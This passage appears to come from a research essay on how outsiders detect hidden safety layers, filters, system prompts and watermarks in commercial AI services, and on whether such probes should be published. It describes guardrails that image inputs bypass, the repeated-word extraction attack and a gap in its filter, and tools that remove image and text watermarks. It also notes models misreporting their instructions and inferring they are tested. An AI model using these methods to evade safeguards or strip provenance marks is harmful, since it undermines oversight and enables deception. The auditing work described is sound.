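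Repeated runs have also become less informative with some newer models. According to OpenAI's GPT-6 guide, developers can't adjust the randomness setting or see token probabilities in reasoning mode, which can't be turned off in GPT-6 Astra. The forum member's experiment with GPT-4.1, which showed the most likely reply to the strange line, would therefore not work with GPT-6 Astra.

Comparing recovered text with a published prompt is the stronger check. Zhang and colleagues note that outsiders generally can't verify prompts recovered from commercial services, but a version of Claude 3's prompt was public in March 2024. The text they recovered closely resembled it and included the current date. The model's stated knowledge cutoff was August 2023, so it had not memorised the published copy. *Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for a helper agent inside Claude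 Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The recovered text scored 0.94 for similarity in meaning to the prompt in the tool's software package. But 26.8% of the 41 commercial models tested named the wrong developer, and such models could easily misreport their instructions too.

A mismatch between a model's output and the published prompt is harder to interpret than a match, because the published version may be out of date or, as happened with Grok in July 2025, may lack some of the text in use. A match can also be misleading if the published prompt was in the model's training data. Anthropic's archive of prompts has been online since August 2024, so the training data of later models may include it. If such a model produces an old prompt word for word, it could be reproducing the archive, and the match would not be evidence of its current instructions.

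## Whether outsiders can tell a hidden layer from the model itself

The date GPT-5 gave Willison had to come from outside the model's weights, but few outputs are that easy to trace. Refusals are especially hard, because a filter's refusal can look just like the model's own.

### Who wrote the refusal

Someone who runs both the filter and the model can simply count. Zhang and colleagues did this in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, their August 2026 study of guardrails. They put a guardrail that reads text in front of two open models and sent 100 harmful requests in each test. Whenever the guardrail blocked a request, it returned a fixed sentence and the model never received the request, so no refusal could come from both. The team counted exact copies of that sentence, then used another model to judge which of the remaining replies were refusals. The guardrail's share is

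blocks / (blocks + the model's own refusals)

The share depended on the input the guardrail received. It was 0% when the harmful request was in a picture, because this guardrail accepts only text. When the request was in disguised text, the guardrail blocked 28 to 30 of the 100 and the model refused another 34 to 44, which gives a share of 41% to 45%. The team then gave the guardrail the undisguised request. It blocked 98, the model refused about one more, and the share rose to 99%. A deployed filter would never receive the undisguised request, but the team found published test code that can pass it to the guardrail without the researcher noticing.

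In another comparison, again with the requests in pictures, the team put two different guardrails in front of the same model. One system refused all 100 requests and the other refused 91. The first system's guardrail could read pictures and produced 99 of the 100 refusals. The second system's guardrail read only text and produced none, so all 91 refusals came from the model. From outside, the two guardrails look like similar filters, one slightly stricter.

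The 99 also overstates how much difference the first guardrail made. The text-only guardrail contributed nothing, so the model would refuse roughly 91 by itself. Removing the picture-reading guardrail would therefore probably have led to about nine fewer refusals. Which part refused is a separate question from whether the model would have refused anyway, and a user with a complaint may care more about the second.

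A filter that blocks nothing may be misclassifying its inputs or not receiving them. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues added harmless requests. Two text-only guardrails had blocked 100 and 81 of 100 harmful requests sent as text, but none of the same requests sent as pictures. They also blocked none of 200 harmless requests sent as pictures, half of which came from a set that filters often mistake for harmful ones. An inaccurate filter would normally block some harmless requests as well as miss harmful ones, but these let all 300 pictures through. With text, the guardrails' block rates were 87 and 80 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for ordinary harmless ones. The guardrails worked on text but never received the pictures. The team could confirm this because its own software dropped each picture before calling the guardrail.

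One defence in the study ran an extra check only on requests that came with an image, so it did nothing for text alone. When a plain white picture was attached, the defence cut the rate of harmful answers from 56% to 16%. The 16% makes the defence look more effective than it is, because the researchers had again supplied the plain request. An outsider who noticed the change might well conclude that the service had a rule about blank images, although any image would have triggered the check.

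All of this depended on knowing the guardrail's fixed sentence. An outsider doesn't know which sentence, if any, comes from a filter. This is an example of Casper and colleagues' complaint that black-box auditors can't test components separately. But other clues sometimes help. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Hackett and Garraghan (2026) that used status codes, response times and wording to tell guardrail blocks from model refusals, scoring 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. In *Peering Behind the Shield*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) identified which of four open-source guardrails a test system was using. They left out rule-based filters, external moderation services and fully proprietary guardrails, and a large provider's own filter may well fall into one of those groups.

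### Looking for a watermark without the key

A text watermark is harder to notice than a refusal, because it only slightly changes the model's choice of words. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) shows how to test for one without the secret key.

In one common kind of watermark, the key and the last few tokens determine which next words become slightly more likely, regardless of any earlier text. Researchers tested for this by having models finish a sentence with one of four fruits, varying both the opening of the sentence and a run of one repeated digit just before the choice. A model without a watermark may choose peaches most often, and more often after some openings than others. But if one run of digits pushes the choice towards peaches after nearly every opening, a watermark is a likely cause.

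To judge whether such a pattern could be an accident, the team arranged the results in a grid, with a row for each opening and a column for each run of digits, and shuffled the grid 10,000 times. Roughly,

*p* = share of shuffled grids with a column pattern at least as strong as the real one

In the main experiments, the test counted as positive only if *p* was below 0.05. If the test's assumptions hold, an unmarked model should produce a false positive no more than about 5% of the time. None of the probes using black pictures or blank messages came with an estimate of how often they would produce false positives.

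Another kind of watermark uses a fixed list of *k* secret values and starts each reply at a random place in the list. Two replies to the same prompt that start at the same place come out identical. On average, *n* requests therefore produce at most

*k* × (1 − (1 − 1/*k*)ⁿ)

different replies. With 256 values, someone who sent the same open-ended prompt 1,000 times would get no more than about 251 different answers, while an unmarked model would hardly ever repeat a long one. The team also devised a test for a third kind, which switches itself off in contexts it has already marked.

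The tests reliably identified the kind of watermark in open models that the team had watermarked, at an estimated cost of less than $3 per test. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024) reported similar success with a different method in *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?* Gloaguen and colleagues also ran their three tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The lowest of the nine *p*-values was 0.135, so they found no evidence of a watermark. They didn't rule one out, since a provider could be using a kind that their tests didn't cover.

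Nobody could tell whether that result was correct, because none of the three companies had said that its model was watermarked. That changed in August 2026. In *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text*, Keverenge (2026) reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude models launched from 2 August would carry an invisible text watermark worldwide, with existing models to follow. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) could therefore try the published test on Claude Fable 5.1, a commercial model whose maker said it was watermarked. None of the ten versions of the test he tried found a watermark.

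Desyatirikov's experiments on an open model suggest one way this could happen. The text version of SynthID, which Anthropic says it uses in some form, doesn't mark a word if the few tokens before it have already occurred. In the standard software, the record of what has occurred starts empty with each reply. Desyatirikov changed it to include the prompt. The watermark kept working, but the test could no longer detect it, because in the test the model is told to copy its context from the prompt. More samples would not have helped. He doesn't know whether Anthropic's version works this way.

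His attempts to repair the test produced false positives. In one redesign, he described the digits in the instruction instead of writing them out, but an unmarked open model associated particular digits with particular fruits. Another redesign passed every check on the open model. On Claude, it gave positive results for both Fable and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic listed as unmarked at the time. The open model came from a different model family, so the checks on it had not revealed a habit that the Claude models shared.

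The final version of the watermark test found a pattern in Fable's replies (*p* at most 0.0005) but none in those of Haiku 4.5 or Sonnet 5. However, Fable had refused 44% of the requests, and refusals were far more common with some digits than with others. Removing particular replies can create a pattern among those that remain. Desyatirikov had decided beforehand that uneven refusals would make the test inconclusive, so he treated the Fable result as inconclusive. The refusals could have come from the model or from a layer in front of it.

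By 8 November, Anthropic listed Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 as watermarked too, so he tested them again. One of them now showed a shift of the same size and pattern as Fable's, with no refusals. This before-and-after comparison is close to the control that outsiders usually lack, and it is better evidence than the original result. If the shift were just a quirk of the model, it would have had to appear at about the time Anthropic added the watermark. The comparison isn't conclusive, because Anthropic could have changed something else as well. The size of the shift is weak evidence by itself, since an unwatermarked open model produced one just as large.

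### Ninety-six endpoints and the models they claimed

Another way to separate a model from its surroundings is to identify the model first. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) did this with requests for one-word answers, such as "Name a smell". Most models give the same few answers, but a model that gives an unusual answer, such as "petrichor" where others give "lavender", tends to give it again.

Parikh built a profile of 94 models from about eight answers to each of 96 questions. To identify an unknown model, he scores each of its answers against every profile:

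(*n* + 0.1) / (*N* + 0.1*V*)

Here *n* is how often the profiled model gave that answer, *N* is how many answers it gave to the question, and *V* is the number of different answers across all the models, plus one. Each model's overall score is the product of its scores for all the answers, and the method picks the model with the highest. If *N* is 8 and *V* is 20, a model that answered "petrichor" six times scores 6.1/10 for that answer and one that never did scores 0.1/10, so this answer alone favours the first model by 61 to 1. With forty answers, the method picked the right model out of 94 in 92.5% of trials, compared with 1.1% for guessing. In a blinded test on a second hosting service, Parikh correctly identified all ten models using the full set of questions.

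He then audited OpenRouter, a marketplace where many companies offer the same open models. He tested 96 endpoints, each one company's hosted version of a model, and 92 matched the model they claimed to be. The four mismatches had quite different explanations.

An endpoint sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick gave answers typical of Google's Gemma 4. Maverick's own profile ranked 91st of 94 as a match. The endpoint called itself Gemma 4 in two of three replies, which is weak evidence alone, but the billing was much stronger evidence. Models split text into tokens differently, and the endpoint charged for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens on three test messages. Those are exactly Gemma 4's counts, while Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. A fixed hidden prompt would have added the same number of tokens each time, but the differences were 5, 3 and 3. The company selling the endpoint replied that it was serving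 Meta's official release and didn't address the token counts. OpenRouter reproduced the counts, and within days the endpoint was no longer listed. Parikh concluded that it was serving Gemma 4 under Maverick's name, and it is hard to see another explanation that fits.

The endpoint for Kimi K2.5 looked like the older Kimi K2. It had a hidden default prompt, which disappeared when Parikh supplied his own, but its answers still matched K2. He then turned off step-by-step reasoning on other companies' copies of K2.5, and those that gave usable answers also looked like K2. That setting probably explains the original match, although an endpoint actually running K2 would have given the same result.

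The other two cases are unresolved. Mistral's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 most resembled a later release on two of three runs. Mistral may have been serving the newer model under the old name, or a short hidden prefix may have altered the answers. A DeepSeek V4 Flash endpoint resembled an Alibaba model on one day and a version of Grok on another. It narrowly missed matching DeepSeek, by about the same margin by which the weakest of the 92 matches succeeded. Its written reasoning included a line about being trained by Google, but models often invent such instructions. Parikh thinks the evidence suggests the endpoint wasn't serving the claimed model but doesn't show which model replaced it.

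Some of the 92 endpoints that matched their claimed model may still have had hidden layers. Nineteen endpoints charged for more input tokens than other hosts of the same model, and 15 of those 19 matched their claimed model. Billing also revealed text added to prompts for companies' own models. Through OpenRouter, a one-line question was billed as 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7. Most of the extra Grok tokens came from a cache on later calls, so that text was the same each time, but Parikh couldn't read it or tell whether xAI or OpenRouter had added it.

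The billed token count can also leave out added context, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4o mini. Several GPT-5 models gave the correct date even though OpenAI billed only for the question. The billing was the same for GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models, but they couldn't give the date, which suggests that OpenAI had stopped supplying it to newer models, at least by this route.

### When a hidden prompt looks like a different model

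Parikh's method selects the nearest match, so it tolerates small differences. Other tests check whether a service behaves exactly like a trusted copy of the model, so a hidden prompt can make them falsely indicate that the model was substituted.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed in *AgentProv* that a system prompt can make tests for a changed model raise false alarms. They left the weights of five small open models unchanged and added a single space, a short standard sentence, or a longer customer-service instruction as the system prompt, so any alarm was false. One established test raised an alarm in 10 of the 15 cases and another in 8, although both are set to raise false alarms only 5% of the time. The single space alone set off the first test on three of the five models. This matters in practice because 44% of the 75 OpenRouter endpoints the team checked departed from the model's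 official chat template.

The team's own test compares which tool a model picks when several would do the same job, such as three programs for creating a calendar entry. It gave one false alarm in the 15 cases and distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. That makes it good at identifying the model, but for the same reason it would be poor at finding a hidden prompt. Someone looking for hidden layers might prefer the oversensitive tests, but running both kinds could also help. If the model's wording has changed but its choice of tools hasn't, added text is a plausible cause.

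*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, treats differences between honest hosts as normal. These hosts choose different levels of randomness, penalties for repetition and default prompts, usually without documenting them. The test simulates 16 to 19 legitimate set-ups and sets its threshold high enough that none of them triggers an alarm more than about 5% of the time. On 26 endpoints that appeared honest from their documentation and behaviour, the false alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%.

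This tolerance makes real substitutions harder to catch. With 200 requests, one in ten of which went to a substitute model, *API-TAIL* raised an alarm at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never raised one in another setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model. With the same tolerance, neither of the two established tests caught any of these substitutions in the settings compared.

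All these tests need a trusted version of the model for comparison. For closed models, Wang and colleagues used the company's official service as the trusted version when they checked resellers. This works well for checking resellers, but it can't reveal a layer in the official service itself.

### One striking reply or many ordinary ones

The more odd inputs a tester tries, the more likely a false positive becomes. Suppose a model with no hidden layer gives a strange reply to 1% of odd inputs. Someone who tries 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one strange reply (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the tester posts only that reply, readers can't tell it from evidence of a hidden layer. Parikh faced the same problem when he compared 96 endpoints with their peers, since a 5% false positive rate would flag about five of them by chance. After he corrected for the number of comparisons, 22 still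 stood out.

Repeating a probe is necessary even when the service seems predictable. For *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) sent identical requests to a hosted model on consecutive days, with its randomness set to zero. Agreement between the two sets of answers was 0.78, below the 0.99 they had required. Agreement was still only about 0.80 when they repeated requests on the same day, so the day's gap wasn't the main cause. Services process many customers' requests together, and the mix can slightly alter the calculations. Zhu and Zhang acknowledge that their task, ranking ten closely matched candidates, made disagreement especially likely. Still, a changed reply is poor evidence that a provider has changed a filter or a prompt. The GPT-4.1 user who got a marketing plan one night and an offer of help eleven hours later may have seen only this kind of variation.

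Published error rates can mislead too, because they depend on assumptions about the service. Wang and colleagues' false alarms came from tests with a nominal error rate of 5%. Desyatirikov's false positive on an unmarked model had a *p*-value below 0.001. In both cases the calculation correctly ruled out chance, but not a cause the designers hadn't considered. Desyatirikov recognised the problem because he had unmarked models to test, which the SynthID project on plain pictures lacked.

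A statistical test therefore shows that something differs, but it usually takes a more specific clue to show which part is responsible. Parikh's word profiles showed that the Maverick endpoint was different, but the token counts ruled out a hidden prompt as the explanation. The best single probes also gave specific clues. GPT-5's date and the error code from OpenAI's repetition filter each showed a source outside the model, without thousands of samples. A strange apology or an unprompted essay doesn't show whether it came from the model or a hidden layer.

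### Whether odd inputs give the test away

A blank message, or one word repeated hundreds of times, doesn't look like ordinary use. If a service treats such messages differently for that reason, testers can learn little from the result about how it treats ordinary ones.

This can happen without anyone recognising a test, as with OpenAI's repetition filter. Fable refused 44% of Desyatirikov's requests, which involved long strings of digits, while its two sibling models refused none. Gloaguen and colleagues found that models often ignored the instruction or always made the same choice when repeated words or numbers appeared outside a natural sentence, so the researchers put the digits in a sentence about buying fruit.

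Wang and colleagues also examined whether a provider could prepare for a test it recognised. They trained a small model to imitate a larger one's choices on 48 of their test questions. It passed on those 48 but failed on 12 it hadn't trained on. The team recommends keeping some questions private and replacing them regularly. Parikh's questions are public, so a dishonest host could send only those to the genuine model. But random sets of 40 questions identified models almost as well, which suggests new questions would work too. Neither study caught a real provider doing this, and Parikh didn't test his proposed remedies.

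The model itself may also infer that it is in a test, as GPT-5 mini could from a date that didn't match the simulation. None of these studies measured whether blank or repetitive inputs lead a model to infer this. A blank message could equally suggest a software fault, and several of the public cases began with such a fault.

A tester can keep inventing everyday questions, but there is only one empty message and there are few kinds of plain picture, so a provider can handle all these near-empty probes with a simple rule, even if the tester keeps them private. The provider may have a good reason for the rule that has nothing to do with auditors. For example, Google has the option of leaving nearly uniform images unmarked. If it does so, a tester who finds no watermark in a black square can't infer from this whether the service watermarks photographs.

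## Whether publishing a probe helps defenders or attackers

A tester who finds a hidden safety layer, or a gap in one, can tell the provider, publish the finding or keep quiet. The choice is awkward because a write-up that can help the provider fix a fault, or let users learn what the provider does to their work, can also show attackers what to try.

### How much depends on the repair

People who favour publication expect it to speed up repairs, since a company is more likely to act on a fault that its customers can read about. They also expect it to correct wrong or incomplete assurances. Some of the cases described earlier support this. Anthropic responded to public criticism by promising to make the Claude Fable 5 safeguards visible, and when a developer complained on OpenAI's forum, the company acknowledged the sentence it was adding to GPT-4o mini's prompts.

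Opponents of publication point out that a published method often comes as a program, which people who could never have discovered the method can still run. If a layer deterred them mainly because it was hard to figure out, publication removes that deterrent. A fix for the layer may also come late or not at all.

Whether publishing a fault reduces harm depends partly on how quickly the provider repairs it. Harm can be measured as the number of people exploiting the fault multiplied by the days it stays open. In an invented example, two people exploit a fault that the provider would leave open for a year if it weren't published. Publishing it brings in another 100 people but makes the provider fix it in five days. The harm is 2 × 365 = 730 without publication and 102 × 5 = 510 with it. If the repair takes 30 days, the harm with publication is 3,060. If no repair is possible, the harm keeps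 growing for as long as people use the method.

If a private report leads to the same five-day repair, the total harm is only 2 × 5 = 10. But a provider under no public pressure may not act in five days, or even in a year. Security researchers usually handle this with *coordinated disclosure*, in which they report the fault privately and agree on how long to wait before publishing.

### Dropbox's report to OpenAI

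Nasr and colleagues told OpenAI about the repeated-word attack on 30 August 2023 and published it 90 days later. OpenAI's first filter appeared around the time of publication, though Breitenbach and Wood are inconsistent about whether it came before or after the paper. Either way, the publication deadline may have done more than the warning to prompt the filter, or OpenAI may have needed three months to build it.

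OpenAI responded much faster to Dropbox's own report. Dropbox reported the gap in that filter on 24 January 2024, and OpenAI widened the filter within five days. OpenAI had asked for 90 days before publication but agreed to an earlier date, and the post appeared on 19 March, five weeks before the 90 days were due to end.

By the time of publication, OpenAI's customers had already received most of the benefit from the private report, so publication was more useful to people running other models. Breitenbach and Wood warned that the attack also worked on many popular open models, which OpenAI's filter did not protect, and that organisations hosting such models would need their own defences. However, Dropbox released the script it had used to find effective repetitions before its internal tool for detecting them, which it only planned to make public later. An attacker could use the script immediately,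 but a defender outside Dropbox still had to build a filter before using the script to test it.

Dropbox also reported that some short requests could keep GPT-4 writing for more than ten minutes, which an attacker might use to run up costs or slow the service for others. OpenAI didn't confirm this as a bug, but it added a time limit, with a message advising developers to ask for shorter replies. A provider can apparently act on a report without publicly accepting the tester's description of the problem.

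The better evidence for publication is Dropbox's use of the Nasr paper. Dropbox's engineers had taken some strange replies for hallucinations. The paper gave them a better explanation, and within weeks they had found the gap that OpenAI had missed. Kerckhoffs expected this kind of benefit when he argued that officers should learn to break ciphers.

### Tools released to everyone

The developer who studied SynthID with plain pictures published his code on GitHub and described the work on the blogging site Medium. It is unknown whether he told Google first. The Verge doesn't mention a private report, and in the statement it printed, Google neither acknowledged one nor complained that there wasn't one.

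Advance notice would probably have helped Google less than it helped OpenAI, because Google can't put a new mark on pictures already in circulation. But 90 days would have been enough to run the tool against the real detector, and the claim might then have been published with a test result. As it was, neither the claim nor the denial was backed by such a test.

Gowal and colleagues had publicly discussed attacks using simple pictures six months earlier, so the project's main addition was an installable program. Its instructions included a request not to pass off AI-generated work as human-made, which critics found hard to reconcile with a tool built to remove evidence of AI generation. Defenders of the release replied that attackers would work out the method anyway, and that silence would leave only honest people unaware of it. That is a reasonable argument for describing the weakness, but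 it doesn't explain why the public needed a finished tool.

It is also unclear how much harm the release did, because nobody has published a test of the tool against Google's detector. If the tool works, people with no technical skill can now do something that previously took weeks of effort. If it doesn't, attackers have gained little, but the release can still do harm because some readers will wrongly believe that SynthID is broken and may distrust a correct result.

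A similar tool soon appeared for Anthropic's text watermark. According to CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, developer Guillaume Meyer released software that he says removes the watermark from text written by Claude. He says he did it because he dislikes how Claude marks text, not to help people commit fraud.

Some writers have an honest reason to want a text watermark removed. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that Anthropic has acknowledged its detector may find a mark in text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread, formatted or translated. That writer could face a false accusation. Someone passing off Claude's work as their own would also want the mark removed, and a removal tool would help both. Anthropic also says that heavy rewriting can make the mark undetectable, so the tool may mostly save effort.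 That still matters, because the mark is meant to make deception take more effort than it is worth.

### The rules for testers

In December 2023, soon after the Nasr paper came out, ChatGPT users found that they could get a warning for asking it to repeat a word. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that the service now flagged such requests as violations of its terms of service and content policy, and concluded that OpenAI had banned the technique.

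The flag shows that a filter matched the request, but not that the terms banned repeating words or that OpenAI would punish anyone for trying. OpenAI seems to have been more relaxed about the practice than the warning implied. Within weeks of the warning, Dropbox's engineers were sending long runs of repeated text to the API, and OpenAI confirmed their findings and let them publish.

The wording of the two messages may also have mattered. Developers whose data happened to trigger the API's filter saw an error about "repetitive patterns", which reads like a technical fault, while ChatGPT users saw a message about breaking the rules. That message could easily have led a curious person with an ordinary account to stop testing, whatever OpenAI's legal position was.

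Company terms can be broad enough to justify caution. OpenAI's terms of use, effective January 2024, barred users from trying to discover the underlying components of its services, extracting output automatically and bypassing protective measures. Read literally, these clauses could cover a script that sends the same blank message 1,000 times to look for a hidden prompt.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published in March 2024 by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, asked AI companies to promise not to take legal action over good-faith research or suspend researchers' accounts for it. The promise about accounts is especially important for black-box testers, because a provider can end their work by closing an account, without going to court.

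A safe harbour would require someone to decide what counts as good faith. Dropbox would easily qualify, because it reported privately and waited for OpenAI's agreement. The SynthID developer is a harder case. His probing was harmless enough, since asking Gemini for black pictures is ordinary use of the service, and the objection is to the removal tool he released afterwards. A safe harbour could reasonably protect the probing without protecting the tool's release.

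In May 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, for good-faith security research. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. The policy also may not cover these probes, because it applies to testing for security flaws, and an undisclosed watermark or system prompt isn't obviously one.

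EU law is more helpful to people who study software on their own computers. Under a 2009 directive, anyone entitled to use a copy of a program may observe, study and test how it works while running it, and a contract can't take that right away. The directive sets narrower conditions for decompiling the code. A person who sends prompts to a remote service has no copy of the program, so the right may not help them. The EU's AI Act extends whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but that protection is meant for people who learn of a breach through their work, which would usually exclude an outside tester.

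### The identifier in Microsoft Paint

Having a copy of the software can also make testing much more conclusive. In August 2026, the software engineer Li found an invisible watermark in the Windows programs Paint and Photos by examining the programs themselves (Li, 2026, *Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks*). He noticed a component whose only visible function was to add a small Copilot logo to AI-generated pictures. At 1.67 megabytes, it seemed too large for that. Anthropic's recent announcement about text watermarks had made him think of hidden marks, so he asked an AI tool to look for one in the code.

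Paint can generate pictures locally on some newer PCs, but it first sends the user's prompt to Microsoft for moderation. The server returns a revised prompt and a 16-byte globally unique identifier (GUID). After the PC generates the picture, Paint writes the identifier into the pixels. If this fails, Paint reports an error and withholds the picture. Photos uses the same kind of identifier, but if it can't write it into the pixels, it logs the failure and delivers the picture anyway, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content*. Users can switch off the Copilot logo, but this does not affect the invisible identifier.

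Near-empty inputs would have been a poor way to find the identifier in Paint's pictures. Someone who asked for a black picture might have noticed a few stray pixel values. Averaging many such pictures, as the SynthID project did, brings out whatever stays the same, but this identifier changes with every request, so averaging would tend to remove it. Even a tester who recovered it from one picture could not have learned from the pixels that a server had issued it during moderation.

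Li could also compare the same picture with and without the watermark, which outsiders cannot do for SynthID, because Paint's watermarking function takes in an unmarked picture and returns a marked one. CyberInsider, a security news site, reports that a test on an artificial picture of 512 by 512 pixels found that a substantial number of the pixels had changed.

The saved files contained an easier clue. Microsoft had disclosed that Paint attaches C2PA metadata, the signed record of a file's origin. In one example that CyberInsider describes, this record named the invisible watermark's algorithm and contained the same identifier as the pixels. A specialist who read the record closely could therefore have suspected a second mark, but including this information in the metadata did not amount to telling ordinary users.

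The identifier appears to be unique to one request, not to a person or a device. It could lead back to a person only if Microsoft kept a record connecting the two, and none of the published evidence shows whether it does. Microsoft is well placed to keep one, because the server that issues the identifier has just received the prompt. Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* goes further than this evidence when it advises readers to treat every AI picture from these programs as if it carried their name.

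Office Watch makes a stronger case when it asks Microsoft to document the identifier, state how long it keeps any link between identifiers and prompts, and explain who can look them up. Those answers would do little to help someone damage the mark. A detailed account of how the program encodes the identifier could help them more, so Li's publication has a downside too. The benefit seems larger in this case, because users learned of a practice that directly affected their pictures and that Microsoft had not clearly explained.

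Neither Tom's Hardware nor CyberInsider includes a response from Microsoft or reports whether Li contacted the company before publishing. Li suggested that the watermark might be a response to new EU rules, but those rules require a detectable mark, not a separate identifier for each prompt, according to a statement quoted by Tom's Hardware.

### The EU duty to mark AI output

The rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. Article 50(2), as quoted by United Nations University, applies to providers of systems "generating synthetic audio, image, video or text content". It requires them to mark the output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable as artificial. A similar California law took effect the same day but doesn't cover text.

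Anthropic introduced its text watermark to comply with Article 50. It doesn't need to mark audio or video because Claude doesn't generate them. OpenAI has also outlined how it will comply, but Axios reported in August that the company's watermarking was mainly for images and audio. Google has to mark text, images, audio and video because its models produce all four.

The duty also falls on small companies that build products on someone else's model. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, the maker of a small EU-based game said that Gemini wrote the game's scenes, so the law required the text to carry a mark. According to the developer, guidelines from the European Commission, which enforces parts of the Act, allow such a company to rely on the model provider's mark. Another developer added that the same guidelines require both the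 mark and a way to detect it to be available.

The game's developer needed to know whether Gemini's text had a watermark, but couldn't find out. Google's SynthID page mentioned text watermarks only for the Gemini app and website. The developer documentation described a tool for people who run their own models, and the model's published description didn't mention watermarks. The developer then checked the data accompanying a live API response and found no information about the text's origin. That didn't rule out a watermark, because a text watermark is in the choice of words.

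A reply on the forum said the text had no watermark and Google had no plans to add one. The same person later corrected this, saying that after checking with "the team", they now understood that all text from the Gemini API did carry SynthID, including text from two of Google's other developer products. Someone asked when this had started. Others asked whether it applied to newer models and to Google's business cloud service. One of them, who provides a WhatsApp assistant for restaurants in Spain, complained that the replies contradicted each other.

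Another reply, written on Google's behalf, was more careful and in some ways less useful. The writer said that Google applies SynthID to several kinds of output and doesn't publish when each model began to carry it, but didn't directly confirm that text from the models in question was marked. The writer referred developers to a Google Cloud resource centre for compliance documents and noted that forum replies are not legal advice.

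According to the reply, Google had no public tool for checking text from its hosted models. It was privately testing a detection service for business customers that handled images, with text support still in development and no release date. Google has since opened its SynthID detector more widely, but *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally* (Romero, 2026) describes it as a detector for images and videos. The wider release addresses an earlier complaint in the thread about a waiting list, but it doesn't help anyone who has to check text.

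The developer couldn't safely rely on a probe instead of Google's answer either. Gloaguen and colleagues found no sign of a watermark in an early Gemini model, but Desyatirikov later showed that the same test can miss a working version of SynthID, so a negative result would not prove that the text was unmarked. A positive result might satisfy the developer, but a regulator would probably want stronger evidence than a statistical pattern from an outsider's experiment.

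The usual security argument for secrecy is weak here, because Google could state which models mark their text, and since when, without revealing the key or the method. An attacker who wants to remove a watermark can assume one is there, but a developer filling in a compliance file needs to know. A public detector is harder to justify, because attackers could use it to check whether their changes had removed the watermark.

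For now, the game's developer can rely on a watermark that only Google can check, or mark the text some other way. Google's free SynthID software for text can't mark the scene, because it works only while a model is generating text and the developer receives the finished scene.

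## Design choices for layers that outsiders will inspect

A provider can assume that somebody will eventually send its service a black square or a blank message and publish the result. Google and Anthropic have both described how they plan for this, and most of their choices involve trade-offs.

### Leaving flat pictures unmarked

Gowal and colleagues describe leaving out the watermark where it would be hard to hide, such as in an all-black picture. The user still gets the picture, which makes this choice gentler than OpenAI's filter for repeated words.

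The risk of leaving some images unmarked depends on which ones the provider exempts. Black squares pose little risk, but the SynthID team also found logos, sparse drawings and pixel art hard to mark, and a fake company logo could do real damage. The team's only example of content to exempt is nearly uniform images.

An outsider can still find roughly where the cutoff is by checking which pictures carry a mark, but that reveals very little about the mark itself. A bigger limitation is that the rule applies only to pictures made after it starts. If the black pictures that Aloshdenny collected did carry SynthID, Google can't take them back by leaving later ones unmarked.

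### Varying the mark

Some detailed pictures are predictable too, such as those an image model has memorised and reproduces. Leaving flat pictures unmarked doesn't help with these, so the team also recommends some randomness in the marks and ties each mark to its picture.

According to Gowal and colleagues, defending against people who extract or transplant watermarks may reduce image quality. Varying the mark from picture to picture also means that honest testers need more samples to confirm a pattern. Variation doesn't hide the presence of a mark, but Google already announces that.

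### Why encoder faults last

Google can update its detector but not the watermarks on pictures already in circulation, so Gowal and colleagues treat threats that the encoder can counter as more important. They write that once an encoder is in use, it is difficult to make its watermarks more varied or to stop people from extracting them.

Google had watermarked over 100 billion images and videos by 19 May 2026, according to PPC Land. *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026) reports a total of more than 180 billion by early October, an increase of roughly 570 million a day. At that rate, if Google took 90 days to replace a faulty encoder, it would mark another 51 billion files in the meantime, and all of them would keep the fault.

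The detector also has to recognise the marks of every earlier encoder. Suppose it looks for three versions separately, and each check wrongly fires on 0.1% of unmarked pictures. If the errors are independent, the combined rate is

1 − 0.999³ ≈ 0.3%

To get back to a 0.1% false-positive rate, Google would have to make each check stricter and miss more genuine watermarks. The SynthID team acknowledges that supporting several versions takes more computing and complicates decisions.

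### Secrets that a provider can replace

In SynthID's image version, the payload is the nearest thing to Kerckhoffs's changeable key. Gowal and colleagues note that payloads derived from private keys become more important when a company releases its watermarking models, because forgery is then the main threat. A forger who has the encoder but not the key doesn't know which payload to write.

Relying on the payload makes detection somewhat less robust. The partner version, SynthID-O, normally uses a separate score to decide whether a mark is present. When the team counted matching payload bits instead, detection after the harshest combinations of edits fell from 98.06% to about 92%.

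A new key also does little to prevent removal, since someone can destroy a mark without knowing what it contains. Old pictures also keep their old marks. If a key leaks, the company can keep accepting it and let forgeries pass, or reject it and stop recognising its own earlier pictures. Stored summaries of genuine pictures could help the company tell those pictures from forgeries, but storage is expensive and false matches increase as the database grows. Gowal and colleagues expect that a company would have to delete summaries after a time.

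### Repairing the cause or blocking the symptom

Yona and colleagues corrected a cause of the repeated-word problem inside Llama 2, whereas OpenAI's filter blocked prompts that triggered it. A repair also gives a prober no error message to study, but it is possible only if the provider is willing to remove the cause.

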